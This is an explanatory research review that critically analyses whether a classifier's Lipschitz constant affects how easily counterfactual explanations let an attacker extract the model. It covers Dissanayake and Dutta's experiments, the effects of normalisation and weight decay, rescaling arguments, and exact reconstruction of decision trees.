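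The obvious remedy, computing the exact constant, is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, as Scaman and Virmaux prove, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. The difficulty is that each ReLU unit is either on or off at a given input. For any one pattern of on and off units, the network is linear and its slope is easy to calculate. The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope among all the patterns that occur. Hidden layers of 20 and 10 units allow 2³⁰ patterns, or about a billion, and every further unit doubles the number. Dissanayake and Dutta note that trained networks usually have far fewer linear pieces than the maximum. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so an exact calculation may still be feasible for networks as small as theirs.

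### Measured lower and upper bounds

For larger networks, researchers bound the constant from above and below. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) uses the product as the upper bound. Its lower bound is the network's largest slope at any training example, since the constant cannot be smaller than a slope the network has.

In one comparison, Khromov and Singh used a small problem with two inputs, three overlapping classes and 45 training points. The lower bound was 135.8 and the upper bound 389.1. A search over a million points in the plane found a steepest slope of 144.2, so the lower bound was only 6% below it, while the upper bound was 2.7 times as large. They attribute the lower bound's closeness to the steepest slopes being near the decision boundary, where there were also training points. In this example, the slope at the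 training points was therefore a good guide to the steepness around the boundary, the region that matters most for extraction.

The upper bound becomes useless for large networks. For the 50-layer image classifier ResNet50, it exceeded the lower bound by about 40 orders of magnitude. Khromov and Singh checked the lower bound on the smaller ResNet18 by averaging pairs of the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes. The slopes at these averaged images were higher, but by less than a factor of two. The true constant near realistic images is therefore unlikely to be close to the upper bound, although this search could miss a steep region far from all the data.

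An upper bound that is far too large can still rise and fall with the true constant. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, varied the size of image classifiers and found that the upper and lower bounds followed the same pattern, both peaking near the size at which a model is just large enough to fit its training data. Khromov and Singh, however, found that adding the lower bound to the training loss as a penalty improved performance on test data but hardly changed the upper bound. A comparison based only on the product could miss such an effect.

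The constant also depends on training choices other than L2 regularisation. Khromov and Singh found that their lower bound grew 63-fold between the start and end of training in a network with one hidden layer of 256 units. They also found that Adam produced much larger constants than plain stochastic gradient descent, even at the end of each training run. More training examples also raised the constant. To isolate the effect of λ, an experimenter therefore has to use the same data and optimiser for every target and train them all to a comparable point.

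Khromov and Singh tested the effect of weight decay on ResNet20, a classifier for small photographs. They trained it with eight decay coefficients between 0 and 0.0025 and kept the rest of the set-up the same. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant fell as the coefficient rose, with a little noise. This is better evidence for the link than any calculation from the weights, because it rests on slopes measured in the trained networks. The result is somewhat surprising because ResNet20 contains batch normalisation.

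### Networks with normalisation layers

A batch-normalisation layer takes the values that a unit produces over a batch of training examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. If the weights just before this layer shrink by 20%, the unit's values, their mean and their standard deviation all shrink by 20% too, so the normalised values stay the same. The network therefore computes the same function and has the same Lipschitz constant.

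When L2 regularisation shrinks a layer's weights by 20% and a normalisation layer follows, the classifier stays the same, but the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms falls by 20% for each such layer. A correct upper bound on the Lipschitz constant must also include the normalisation layer, which stretches distances by its learned scale divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation has fallen to 80% of its earlier value, so this factor rises by 25% and cancels the reduction (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Multiplying only the norms of the weight matrices would therefore give a smaller constant for an identical classifier.

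van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, showed that the same cancellation occurs with two related methods. Weight normalisation divides by the length of the weight vector. Layer normalisation uses the mean and standard deviation over all the units of a layer, so there the cancellation requires the whole weight matrix to shrink uniformly. In all these networks, training can make the penalty on the normalised weights as small as it likes without making the function any simpler. van Laarhoven concluded that L2 regularisation has no regularising effect on them.

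L2 regularisation affects how fast a network with normalisation layers learns. When the weights before a normalisation layer are smaller, their gradients are larger, and the same learning rate changes the direction of the weight vector more. In plain gradient descent, the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖², so shrinking the weights by 20% raises it by 56%. Without weight decay, the weights tend to keep growing and the effective learning rate falls towards zero.

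van Laarhoven tested this on small photographs with a network of four convolutional layers and batch normalisation. Across many combinations of η and λ, the test error was roughly the same wherever the effective learning rate was the same. In another run, van Laarhoven rescaled the weights to length 1 after every step, so that λ could no longer change their size. The coefficient then had almost no influence on the error, except at large values.

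Later papers agree on the mechanism but disagree on whether weight decay still regularises the network. *Understanding the Disharmony between Weight Normalization Family and Weight Decay* (2019) agrees with van Laarhoven, arguing that adjusting the learning rate at each step can completely reproduce the effect of weight decay. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) also attributes nearly all of the benefit in batch-normalised networks to the effective learning rate, but adds that a higher learning rate makes the updates noisier and that this noise acts as a regulariser. Weight decay could therefore still lead to a different, smoother function, though not by shrinking the network's output.

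The cancellation does not apply to every parameter. According to *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019), decay on a normalisation layer's scale and shift can still regularise the network if some path from that layer to the output contains no further normalisation. The same reasoning applies to a final linear layer with no normalisation after it. Halving its weights halves the part of the logit that depends on the input, and therefore halves the logit's Lipschitz constant.

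Either or both routes could explain the smaller constants that Khromov and Singh measured in ResNet20, which ends in such a linear layer, but their experiment does not separate the two. A stronger L2 penalty can accompany a smaller constant in a normalised network, but the bound (S/L)^(L/2) does not apply to such networks, so it cannot explain the result.

### Direct control of the constant

An experimenter who wants to cap a target's Lipschitz constant at a particular value can impose the cap during training instead of searching for a suitable λ. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, divides the methods into five groups: constraining the weight matrices, penalising the network's gradients, using activation functions with a known limit, enlarging the margin between classes, and building the limit into the architecture.

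*Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) describes an early method of the first kind. The method calculates an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant layer by layer and keeps the network within a chosen limit throughout training. Besides Euclidean distance, it works with the sum of the absolute differences between features and with the largest single difference.

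Khromov and Singh used a similar constraint, limiting the product of spectral norms to 10 in some networks and 1 in others. So that the networks could still fit the data, they multiplied the logits by 10 and 40 respectively. The logits entering the training loss could therefore still have Lipschitz constants of up to 100 and 40, so such a limit is meaningful only when considered together with any later multiplication.

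*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of constraining weight matrices. Ordinary weight decay shrinks all singular values by the same proportion, while spectral weight decay shrinks only the largest. Spectral normalisation rescales the whole matrix to a chosen spectral norm, and spectral capping reduces only the singular values above a chosen limit. The table shows one exaggerated step of each method on a matrix with singular values 3, 2.5 and 0.5, where the aim is to reduce the spectral norm to 2.

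| Method | Singular values afterwards | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay by one third | 2, 1.67, 0.33 | 2 |
| Spectral weight decay by one third | 2, 2.5, 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Spectral normalisation to 2 | 2, 1.67, 0.33 | 2 |
| Spectral capping at 2 | 2, 2, 0.5 | 2 |

Spectral weight decay doesn't reduce the norm to 2 in this example, because the second singular value becomes the largest. Weight decay and spectral normalisation do, but they also shrink the smallest singular value, which didn't need reducing. Capping leaves that value unchanged. Weight decay by one third gives a norm of 2 only because the norm was 3, whereas spectral normalisation sets it to 2 whatever its previous value.

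With a suitable optimiser, however, ordinary weight decay can guarantee a limit as well. Newhouse and colleagues used Muon, an optimiser whose updates add at most the learning rate η to a matrix's spectral norm. In their notation, weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − λη at each step. Growth and shrinkage balance when the norm w satisfies

w = w(1 − λη) + η

which gives w = 1/λ. A matrix that starts below this value cannot exceed it. With λ = 1/3, four layers would each have a norm of at most 3, and their product could never exceed 81. The more common optimiser AdamW offers no such guarantee, because nothing limits the spectral norm of its updates.

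The choice of training method can greatly change the bound at the same accuracy. Newhouse and colleagues trained two image classifiers that both reached about 45% accuracy. The one trained with Muon and spectral capping had an upper bound of 15.2, and the one trained with AdamW and ordinary weight decay had an upper bound of 7,618.8. Both figures use a rescaled spectral norm, so they are comparable with each other but not with the Euclidean constants above. The upper bounds differ by a factor of about 500, but the true constants may differ by much less. The constrained classifier was still less sensitive, since it kept more of its accuracy as deliberate perturbations of the images grew, and its confidence in the correct class fell more slowly. The experiment changed the optimiser and the constraint together, so the improvement cannot be attributed to either one alone.

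Transformers are harder to constrain because their standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. Newhouse and colleagues had to modify these layers. A small transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. On internet text, a 145-million-parameter model with a bound below 10 reached only 21%, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. Matching the unconstrained model's accuracy required loosening the constraints until the upper bound reached 10²⁶⁴.

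On a sample of text, the largest internal value in the constrained model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained one. The constraints had clearly kept the model's internal values small, and an upper bound of 10²⁶⁴ on its Lipschitz constant is too loose to be a useful measure of how sensitive it is to its inputs.

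## The experiment that varied regularisation and measured extraction

Dissanayake and Dutta tested the link between smoothness and extraction by training targets with different L2 coefficients and attacking each with Counterfactual Clamping. For a given number of queries, fidelity tended to be lower when the target's estimated Lipschitz constant was larger. But changing the L2 coefficient also changes much else about a classifier, and the experiment does not separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the Lipschitz constant.

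### Design and result

The targets had three hidden layers of 20, 10 and 5 units, and the surrogates had two of 20 and 10. A target of this size has roughly 500 to 800 weights and biases, depending on which of the paper's four datasets it is used with. The experiment varied only the target's L2 coefficient and kept the surrogate's at 0.001, the value that Dissanayake and Dutta use for most models in their other experiments.

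Dissanayake and Dutta usually begin by training a target on one part of a dataset. They then run the attack with records from another part, measure the surrogate's fidelity, and repeat the attack with larger sets of up to 400 records. This produces a curve of fidelity against the number of queries. They repeat the whole procedure, usually 50 or 100 times, with a newly trained target each time, and average the curves.

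The estimate of a target's Lipschitz constant is the product of the spectral norms of its four weight matrices, which is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the logit. Targets trained with the same coefficient still differ a little because training starts from random weights, so each curve comes with the mean and standard deviation of this product.

The curves for larger products tended to be lower. In their text, Dissanayake and Dutta don't give a figure for the size of the effect or say which dataset and target coefficients they used.

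The finding would matter to anyone who offers a model for public use. Dissanayake and Dutta note that a smaller Lipschitz constant usually goes with better generalisation, meaning better predictions on records outside the training data. If smoothness itself made extraction easier, a lender that improved its model by making it smoother would also make it easier to copy.

### How far the theorem supports the result

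Dissanayake and Dutta write that the result follows the insight of Theorem 3.10, which limits how far the two models' probabilities can differ in the cells that the target's boundary crosses. The theorem uses local Lipschitz constants of the probability, while the experiment estimates a global upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the logit.

Suppose one target has a product of 80 and another has a product of 20, but both logits have a slope of 5 throughout the cells around the boundary, so both probabilities have a slope of 1.25 at the boundary. If the surrogates are equally smooth, the theorem gives the same error bound for both targets, even though their estimated constants differ by a factor of four.

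The theorem also uses the surrogate's Lipschitz constant, which the experiment did not control. Dissanayake and Dutta describe the surrogates as fixed, but only their architecture and L2 coefficient were fixed. Their weights depend on the target's responses to queries, so the surrogate's constant can change from one target to the next. Without an estimate of that constant, we can't tell how much the sum in the theorem changed.

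Even with the right constants, 400 queries are far too few for the theorem to guarantee anything useful on data like these. HELOC, the home-credit dataset, has ten features in these experiments. If both models have a constant of 1, the theorem limits the error to less than 0.5 only when the cells have sides shorter than

0.5 / (√10 × 2) = 0.079

The guarantee requires a counterfactual in each of these cells that the boundary crosses. A flat boundary parallel to one face of the ten-dimensional cube crosses about 1/0.079⁹ of them, or 8 billion.

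The theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, so it can indicate which direction to expect but is not enough to predict the result. Showing that steep targets must be hard to copy would require a lower bound.

### Other things that the L2 coefficient changes

The most obvious alternative explanation is the shape of the boundary. Dissanayake and Dutta remark that a more convoluted boundary might need more queries, an effect that does not involve the Lipschitz constant. A weak penalty lets a network bend its boundary around individual training records, including ones with misleading labels. A strong penalty discourages such bends, and the simpler boundary may make the target easier to copy.

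Accuracy can change for the same reason. A moderate penalty removes bends that fit only noise, which makes the target more accurate on new records, but too strong a penalty removes real structure and lowers accuracy. Dissanayake and Dutta's text gives no accuracies for the targets in this experiment, so it is unclear whether the targets that were easier to copy were as accurate as the others.

As the regularisation coefficient grows, training pushes all the weights towards zero until the logit no longer depends on the input. The Lipschitz constant is then zero, and the target assigns every input to the same class. Such a target is useless as a classifier, even though a surrogate can copy it perfectly after one query.

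Less extreme penalties can also change the share of applicants whom the target approves. A surrogate that approves everyone has a fidelity of 90% against a target that approves 90% of the held-out records, but only 50% against one that approves half of them. The share also affects how many counterfactuals the attacker receives, since one-sided counterfactuals come only with refusals. Over 200 queries, a target that refuses half of the applicants returns 100 counterfactuals, while one that refuses a fifth returns 40.

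The counterfactuals may get better or worse as the target becomes smoother. In most of their experiments, Dissanayake and Dutta used an implementation of a method by Wachter and colleagues, which searches for the nearest point in the other class. If such a search follows the slope of the probability, it can stall on a steep target. For example, if the logit rises by 40 per unit of distance from the boundary, the slope of the probability at a distance of 0.4 is only about 0.000005, so the search has almost nothing to follow. With a logit slope of 10, it is 0.18 at the same distance.

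The generator's stopping rule could instead make the steep target's boundary easier to locate. Suppose the search stops as soon as the probability reaches 0.55. It then ends 0.02 past the boundary if the logit's slope is 10, but only 0.005 past it if the slope is 40. Measuring how far the counterfactuals lay from each target's boundary would show the net effect, which depends on the details of the generator.

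Black and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, give another reason to expect such an effect. They found that a small change to a deep network often returns a counterfactual to its original class, and that moving the counterfactual farther from the queried input did not reliably prevent this. According to their analysis, whether a counterfactual stays valid across related models depends on the model's Lipschitz continuity around it and the model's confidence in its prediction there. A surrogate is also a related model, although it learns from the target's answers rather than the original labels. It might therefore reproduce a smooth target's counterfactuals more easily, but Black and colleagues did not study extraction.

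Finally, the fixed surrogate may suit some targets better than others. Its regularisation coefficient of 0.001 biases it somewhat towards smooth solutions. If a target trained with a much weaker penalty has a boundary with many bends, the surrogate may smooth them out even when the attacker has enough data to find them. An attacker who lowered the surrogate's coefficient might do better.

One way to check this is to train surrogates with several regularisation coefficients against every target. If the best coefficient for the surrogate increases with the target's, the curves partly reflect how well the two training procedures match. If targets with small Lipschitz constants remain easier to copy even when each surrogate has its best coefficient, this match does not explain the result.

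### Deeper targets that were easier to copy

Dissanayake and Dutta also attacked targets with different numbers of layers on three of their datasets. The table gives the fidelity in per cent for Clamping with 100 queries and a surrogate with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units. The column headings list the number of units in each of the target's hidden layers.

| Dataset | Reference set | Target 20, 10 | Target 20, 10, 5 | Target 20, 20, 10, 5 |
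|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | held-out records | 89 | 84 | 95 |
| Adult Income | evenly spread | 81 | 84 | 88 |
| COMPAS | held-out records | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| COMPAS | evenly spread | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| HELOC | held-out records | 94 | 94 | 99 |
| HELOC | evenly spread | 92 | 91 | 98 |

On HELOC, the surrogate's predictions differed from the shallowest target's on 6% of held-out records and from the deepest target's on 1%. The deepest target was also the easiest to copy on Adult Income, while depth made little difference on COMPAS. Clamping does not explain the pattern, because surrogates trained on counterfactuals as ordinary approved examples also matched the deepest target more often, on 98% of HELOC's held-out records compared with 90% for the shallowest.

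However, deeper targets were not steadily easier to copy. On the held-out Adult records, the target with three hidden layers was the hardest to copy with 100 queries. With 200 queries, the surrogate reached 93% against both this target and the shallowest one.

Similarity between the surrogate's architecture and the target's does not explain why the deepest target was easier to extract. On the held-out Adult records, the surrogate with the same four hidden layers as the target agreed with it 92% of the time, compared with 95% for the surrogate with two. On HELOC, every surrogate agreed with the deepest target on at least 97% of inputs, whatever the surrogate's architecture, training method or reference set. Either a simple boundary or a target that put nearly everyone in one class would explain the HELOC result, and the published fidelity figures are not enough to tell which is correct.

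These results show that a larger network is not necessarily harder to extract. They could also be evidence against a simple link between the Lipschitz constant and extraction, but that depends on the constants, which Dissanayake and Dutta do not report for these targets. In the networks that Scaman and Virmaux measured, the product of spectral norms was far larger at ten layers than at four. The deepest HELOC target was the easiest to copy, so if it also had the largest product, and therefore the largest estimated constant, the result would contradict the regularisation experiment. But the penalty may have left that target unusually smooth, in which case the two experiments would agree. Calculating the products for these targets would show which is the case.

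The fidelity figures are also less stable than they appear in the table. When Dissanayake and Dutta separately compared Clamping with the DualCF attack, they again used one-sided counterfactuals, 100 HELOC queries and a surrogate with the target's architecture. Clamping's fidelity was 90% on held-out records and 84% on evenly spread inputs, 4 and 8 points lower than in the matching column of the table. Dissanayake and Dutta caution that their exact results often vary with how the data is split, the starting weights and the randomness of the counterfactual generator.

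Chance alone probably does not explain an 8-point gap between averages. If fidelity has a standard deviation of 5 points across repetitions, an average of 50 repetitions has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1 point. The two comparisons may differ in some setting that the paper does not mention. Comparing fidelities from separate experiments in the paper is therefore a poor way to judge the effect of the Lipschitz constant, and the regularisation experiment needs a control within the same set-up.

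### The missing control

A suitable control would change the Lipschitz constant without moving the boundary. Multiplying a trained target's logit by a positive number does this, because the logit keeps its sign and so every input keeps its class.

Suppose a trained target has a product of 80. Multiplying its output layer's weights and bias by 1/4 gives a version with a product of 20, and multiplying them by 4 gives one with 320. The experimenter would send the same queries to all three versions and train each surrogate from the same starting weights. The three versions have the same accuracy, boundary and share of refusals, so none of these could explain a difference in fidelity.

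The change in steepness could still affect the counterfactual generator. The experimenter would therefore run the attack twice, once with the exact closest counterfactuals and once with the practical generator. If steepness affected fidelity only with the practical generator, the quality of its counterfactuals would explain the effect.

The same operation could test the original result more directly. If two of the targets trained with different L2 coefficients had products of 200 and 20, dividing the steeper one's logit by 10 would make the products equal while preserving the penalty's effect on the boundary. If the rescaled target is still harder to copy, the difference in estimated constants cannot be the reason.

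Neither test would need much computing power. Dissanayake and Dutta ran all their experiments on two computers, one with a laptop graphics card, and have published their code.

### Later work and scope

Dissanayake's project page, *Counterfactual Explanations and Model Reconstruction*, lists four 2025 papers that he co-wrote after the extraction paper or alongside it. Two are about retrieving counterfactuals privately, one is about counterfactuals for groups of models, and one is about using counterfactuals to train smaller language models from larger ones with few examples. Judging by their titles, none is about the Lipschitz result. Zhao and colleagues included Clamping in their 2025 experiments, but they compared attack methods, not targets of different smoothness.

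The regularisation experiment covers a narrow range of models. Its target models have 35 hidden units and two classes, and all four of the paper's real datasets are tabular, with at most 24 features. Image classifiers have thousands of inputs and often contain normalisation layers, which weaken the connection between the L2 penalty and the Lipschitz constant.

Repeating the experiment on such networks would also require a better estimate of the Lipschitz constant, because the product of spectral norms is far too loose a bound for them. Slopes measured near the decision boundary would be more informative and closer to the local constants in Theorem 3.10.

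## Why the Lipschitz constant alone does not determine extraction difficulty

An attacker who receives only classes and counterfactuals is trying to recover the decision boundary. The Lipschitz constant alone does not determine how hard this is, because classifiers with the same boundary can have very different constants, and a classifier with a given constant can have a simple or a very complex boundary. The constant could still be a useful indicator if ordinary training tends to produce small constants and simple boundaries together.

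### Rescaling the logit

Multiplying the bank's logit by a positive number changes the logit's Lipschitz constant but none of the bank's decisions. The table shows the effect on the refused applicant with income 0.3 and debt 0.6.

| Logit multiplied by | Logit's constant | Probability's constant | Applicant's probability | Closest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | (0.42, 0.44) |
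| 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.12 | (0.42, 0.44) |
| 10 | 100 | 25 | 0.000000002 | (0.42, 0.44) |

The closest counterfactual stays where it is because its definition involves only distances and classes, not probabilities.

The Clamping attack of Dissanayake and Dutta uses no other information about the target. If the attacker sends the same queries to all three versions and starts training from the same random weights, the attack produces the same surrogate each time, with the same fidelity, even though their Lipschitz constants differ by a factor of 100.

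Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing any network's logits by its Lipschitz constant L gives a network with a constant of 1. The new network has the same decision boundary, so its accuracy and each input's distance to the boundary are unchanged.

With several classes, there are also more ways to change the logits without changing any label. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, note that adding the same linear function of the input to every logit preserves all the labels. For example, a lender that sorts applicants into three classes could add 1,000 × income to all three logits. Each logit would become extremely steep, but their ranking would stay the same. An attacker who sees only the predicted classes therefore cannot work out the target's Lipschitz constant,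 however many queries they send.

Ito and colleagues developed an attack that lets an attacker closely copy a ReLU network without knowing the scale. The network's decision boundary bends where one of its units switches on or off. The attack locates these bends from class labels alone and uses them to calculate the weights layer by layer. The targets had four or six hidden layers of 16 units and were trained on small images of digits or clothing. Every copy agreed with its target on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. However, the attacker must know the architecture and be able to send any input at high numerical precision, which a bank's customers usually cannot do.

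The rescaling argument shows that a small Lipschitz constant does not itself make a target easier to copy from labels and closest counterfactuals. Smoother targets may still have simpler boundaries, though, because in practice people don't make a model smoother by multiplying its finished logit by 0.1. Dissanayake and Dutta, for example, varied the L2 penalty during training, which can move the boundary as well as flatten the output.

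Rescaling also reveals an unnecessary term in the bound on the surrogate's error. On the target's boundary, all three versions of the bank's model give a probability of 0.5 and the surrogate is the same, so the actual error is the same. Yet the bound (γ_m + γ_m̃) × δ grows with the target's constant γ_m. The target's term in that bound comes from |m(w) − m(x)|, the change in the target's output between the counterfactual w and the boundary point x. If w lies exactly on the boundary, both outputs are 0.5 and the change is zero. What remains is

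|m̃(x) − m(x)| ≤ γ_m̃ × δ

With closest counterfactuals, which lie on the target's boundary, bounding the surrogate's error along that boundary requires only the surrogate's Lipschitz constant. The target's constant matters at inputs away from the boundary, or when the counterfactuals lie past it.

### From output error to boundary error

Dissanayake and Dutta compare the target's and surrogate's output probabilities because, they argue, making these similar would force the decision boundaries to overlap. This also requires the surrogate's output to change quickly enough around the target's boundary. If it changes too slowly there, a small error in the surrogate's probabilities can put its boundary far from the target's.

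To derive the condition, take a point x on the target's boundary, where m(x) = 0.5. The original bound says that the surrogate's probability at x differs from 0.5 by at most (γ_m + γ_m̃) × δ. Suppose that the surrogate's probability is too high, so that it approves x with some confidence. Now move from x straight across the target's boundary, in the direction in which the surrogate's probability falls. If it falls by at least s per unit of distance all the way to 0.5, the surrogate's boundary lies within a distance of

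(γ_m + γ_m̃) × δ / s

The same argument works in the other direction if the probability is too low. The result limits the width of the strip where the two models disagree, and therefore the loss of fidelity.

The distance has to be measured across the boundary. If both models output 0.5 at every counterfactual, the surrogate's boundary passes through all of them, so some part of it is within δ of x. Between two counterfactuals, however, the surrogate's boundary can still be far from the target's.

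For example, suppose the target approves everyone with a debt of up to 0.5, whatever their income, and counterfactuals lie at intervals of 0.1 along the line where debt is 0.5. A surrogate's probability is 0.5 at each counterfactual and rises to 0.51 midway between them, so its error on the target's boundary is at most 0.01. If its probability falls by only 0.05 per unit of debt, the surrogate's boundary at the midpoints is 0.2 above the target's. The boundary then forms a row of triangular teeth that cover a tenth of the square of applicants, so the surrogate's fidelity is 90%. With the same output error and a slope of 1, the teeth would be only 0.01 high and the fidelity would be 99.5%.

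The formula also shows why smoothness alone does little to improve the reconstruction. The derivation also holds for logits, with 0 in place of 0.5. If the target's and surrogate's logits both have a Lipschitz constant of 10, the surrogate's slope is 10 and δ is 0.05, the surrogate's boundary lies within (10 + 10) × 0.05 / 10 = 0.1 of the target's. Dividing both logits by 10 reduces the bound on the logit error from 1 to 0.1, but it also reduces the slope to 1, so the bound on the boundary distance is still (1 + 1) × 0.05 / 1 = 0.1. For probabilities, the two reductions cancel only approximately, because the sigmoid flattens away from 0.5.

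Trained networks are often steep where this condition requires it, which supports the original bound. In the small example that Khromov and Singh searched exhaustively, the steepest slopes lay near the decision boundary. If the surrogate's slope on the way to its boundary is close to its Lipschitz constant, a small output error does imply a small boundary error. However, if the target's Lipschitz constant is also similar, the formula reduces to about 2δ, which contains no Lipschitz constant, and the guarantee then depends on how densely the counterfactuals cover the boundary. A network can also be steep at some places on its boundary and nearly flat at others, and the formula depends on the smallest slope, not the largest.

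### Counterfactuals that overshoot the boundary

With practical counterfactuals, a smoother target can even be harder to copy. A generator that stops at a probability of 0.55 overshoots the boundary by roughly 0.05 divided by the slope of the probability at the boundary. The bank's original model has a slope of 2.5, so the overshoot is 0.02. Dividing the model's logit by 10 reduces the slope to 0.25 and increases the overshoot to 0.2.

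If the attacker draws the surrogate's boundary through these counterfactuals, the surrogate wrongly refuses every applicant between them and the true boundary. The strip containing these applicants covers about 2.5% of the square of applicants for the original model and about 24% for the smoother one. The surrogates' fidelities would therefore be about 97.5% and 76%, even though the two target models have the same boundary.

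This effect depends on the generator's stopping rule. One of the generators that Dissanayake and Dutta tested returns the nearest record that the target accepts. It uses only classes and distances, so rescaling the target would not change which records it returns. Clamping also limits the effect, because it does not force the surrogate's boundary through the counterfactuals. The calculation still rules out a general claim that smoother targets are easier to extract, because with a fixed probability margin, flattening the output means each counterfactual shows the boundary's location less precisely.

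### Complicated boundaries with a constant of 1

A small Lipschitz constant places no limit on how complicated a boundary can be. Béthune and colleagues prove that for any way of dividing the inputs into two classes, under a mild technical condition, there is a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 whose sign gives the right class everywhere. An example is the signed distance function, which gives the distance from the input to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving an input by 0.1 can change its distance to the boundary by at most 0.1, however jagged the boundary is, so the constant is never more than 1.

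Trained networks with a small Lipschitz constant can also represent intricate boundaries. Béthune and colleagues trained networks whose constant cannot exceed 1. The networks' weight matrices are orthogonal, so they do not stretch distances, and the activation function sorts pairs of values instead of setting negative ones to zero. One network learned a ring-shaped region bounded by Koch snowflakes, which are fractal curves made by repeatedly adding smaller triangles to the sides of a triangle. Four rounds turn a triangle into a figure with 768 sides.

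Another network memorised random labels for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with 99.96% accuracy. This is an extreme case for extraction because the labels were assigned independently, so an attacker who queried half of the photographs would learn nothing about the labels of the other half. A surrogate trained on those answers would match the target on only about 1% of the remaining photographs, the rate expected from guessing. Although the target is as smooth as its designers could require, an attacker can learn almost nothing from it beyond the labels of the photographs queried.

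The best reply is that a network with a small Lipschitz constant has to be unsure of its answers where its boundary is intricate. Suppose a band of approved applicants, 0.1 wide, runs through a region of refused ones. The middle of the band is 0.05 from the boundary, so a logit with a constant of 1 can reach at most 0.05 there, which is a probability of 0.51. With a constant of 10 the probability can reach 0.62, and with a constant of 100 it can reach 0.99. A bank that insists on confident predictions could not use a network with a constant of 1 to represent the band.

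The number of applicants a model can label freely depends on its margin as well as its Lipschitz constant. With a margin of M, the logit is at least M for approved applicants and at most −M for refused ones. If the constant is 1, two applicants in different classes must then be at least 2M apart. When M is 0.1, a grid of 36 applicants fits into the unit square at this spacing, and the model can divide them into classes in any pattern. When M is 0.05, a grid of 121 fits. Béthune and colleagues show that the largest number of points that can be labelled freely is finite for every positive margin. With d inputs, this number grows in proportion to (1/M)^d, and with no margin it is unlimited.

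The Lipschitz constant limits the boundary's complexity if the required confidence is fixed. But a model with a constant of 10 and a margin of 1 can have as complex a boundary as one with a constant of 1 and a margin of 0.1, because only the ratio of the constant to the margin matters, as with the boundary slope. An attacker who sees only the predicted classes doesn't know the margin, and a service that uses 0.5 as its threshold doesn't require one.

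### Exact extraction of decision trees

Decision trees, by contrast, have no finite Lipschitz constant because their output jumps. A tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, which divides the input space into rectangles, and it gives the same answer throughout each rectangle.

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) nevertheless shows how to reconstruct trees exactly. Its algorithm, the Tree Reconstruction Attack, starts by treating the whole input space as one rectangle.

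1. Query the centre of the rectangle and ask for a counterfactual inside it.
2. If there is one, cut the rectangle at the counterfactual's value for every feature that differs from the query.
3. If there is none, give the whole rectangle the class of its centre.
4. Repeat with the remaining rectangles until all of them have a class.

In one example with two features, the first query is (0.5, 0.5) and the counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4). Only the second feature changes, so the attacker knows that the tree has a threshold at 0.4 on that feature and splits the square of possible inputs there. A later query in the part above 0.4 reveals a threshold at 0.7 on the first feature.

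The cuts are exact because a counterfactual changes feature values only to the target model's own thresholds. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) explains that the best counterfactual for a tree-based model is the projection of the query onto the nearest rectangle with another class. Projection leaves a feature unchanged if its value is already within the rectangle's range and otherwise moves it to the rectangle's edge, which is one of those thresholds. If a rectangle contains no counterfactual, the attacker learns the class of every input in it from a single query.

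The number of queries depends on the thresholds. With s₁ thresholds on the first feature, s₂ on the second and so on, it is at most

2 × (s₁ + 1) × (s₂ + 1) × … × (s_d + 1) − 1

If every threshold in a decision tree extends across the whole input space, the number of rectangles is found by adding one to the number of thresholds on each feature and multiplying the results. The attacker needs one query to confirm each rectangle and one for each split of a rectangle in two, and there is one fewer split than there are rectangles. A tree with a single threshold therefore takes at most 3 queries. With four thresholds on each of two features the limit is 49, and with four on each of ten features it is about 20 million. None of these trees has a finite Lipschitz constant, so the constant does not indicate which are easier to extract.

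Khouna and colleagues also tested the attack on random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The target forests were trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, and the figures are averages over five runs.

| Trees in the forest | Nodes in the forest | Queries for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
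| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

The largest forest has about 19 times as many nodes as the smallest but took only twice as many queries to extract. Many of the trees repeat the same distinctions, so a much smaller tree can describe the whole forest. The query counts are also low partly because the dataset has only five features in this experiment, three of them binary. Two attacks that train a surrogate on counterfactuals, given 3,000 queries each, reached between 98% and 100% fidelity but did not guarantee an exact copy.

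The theory of Dissanayake and Dutta does not cover trees, so it gives no guarantee for extracting them, but it does not predict that extraction will be hard either. The tree attack also has advantages that their attack lacks. The attacker must know that the boundary runs parallel to the axes, and the service must give counterfactuals for both classes inside any rectangle the attacker chooses. The query counts in this example therefore do not show that jumps make a model easier to copy than a smooth output does.

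Other results from the same experiments suggest that extraction difficulty depends instead on whether the surrogate has the right kind of boundary from the start. Among the attacks that train a surrogate, neural-network surrogates always did worse against trees than tree or forest surrogates did, even though the targets were equally steep in both cases.

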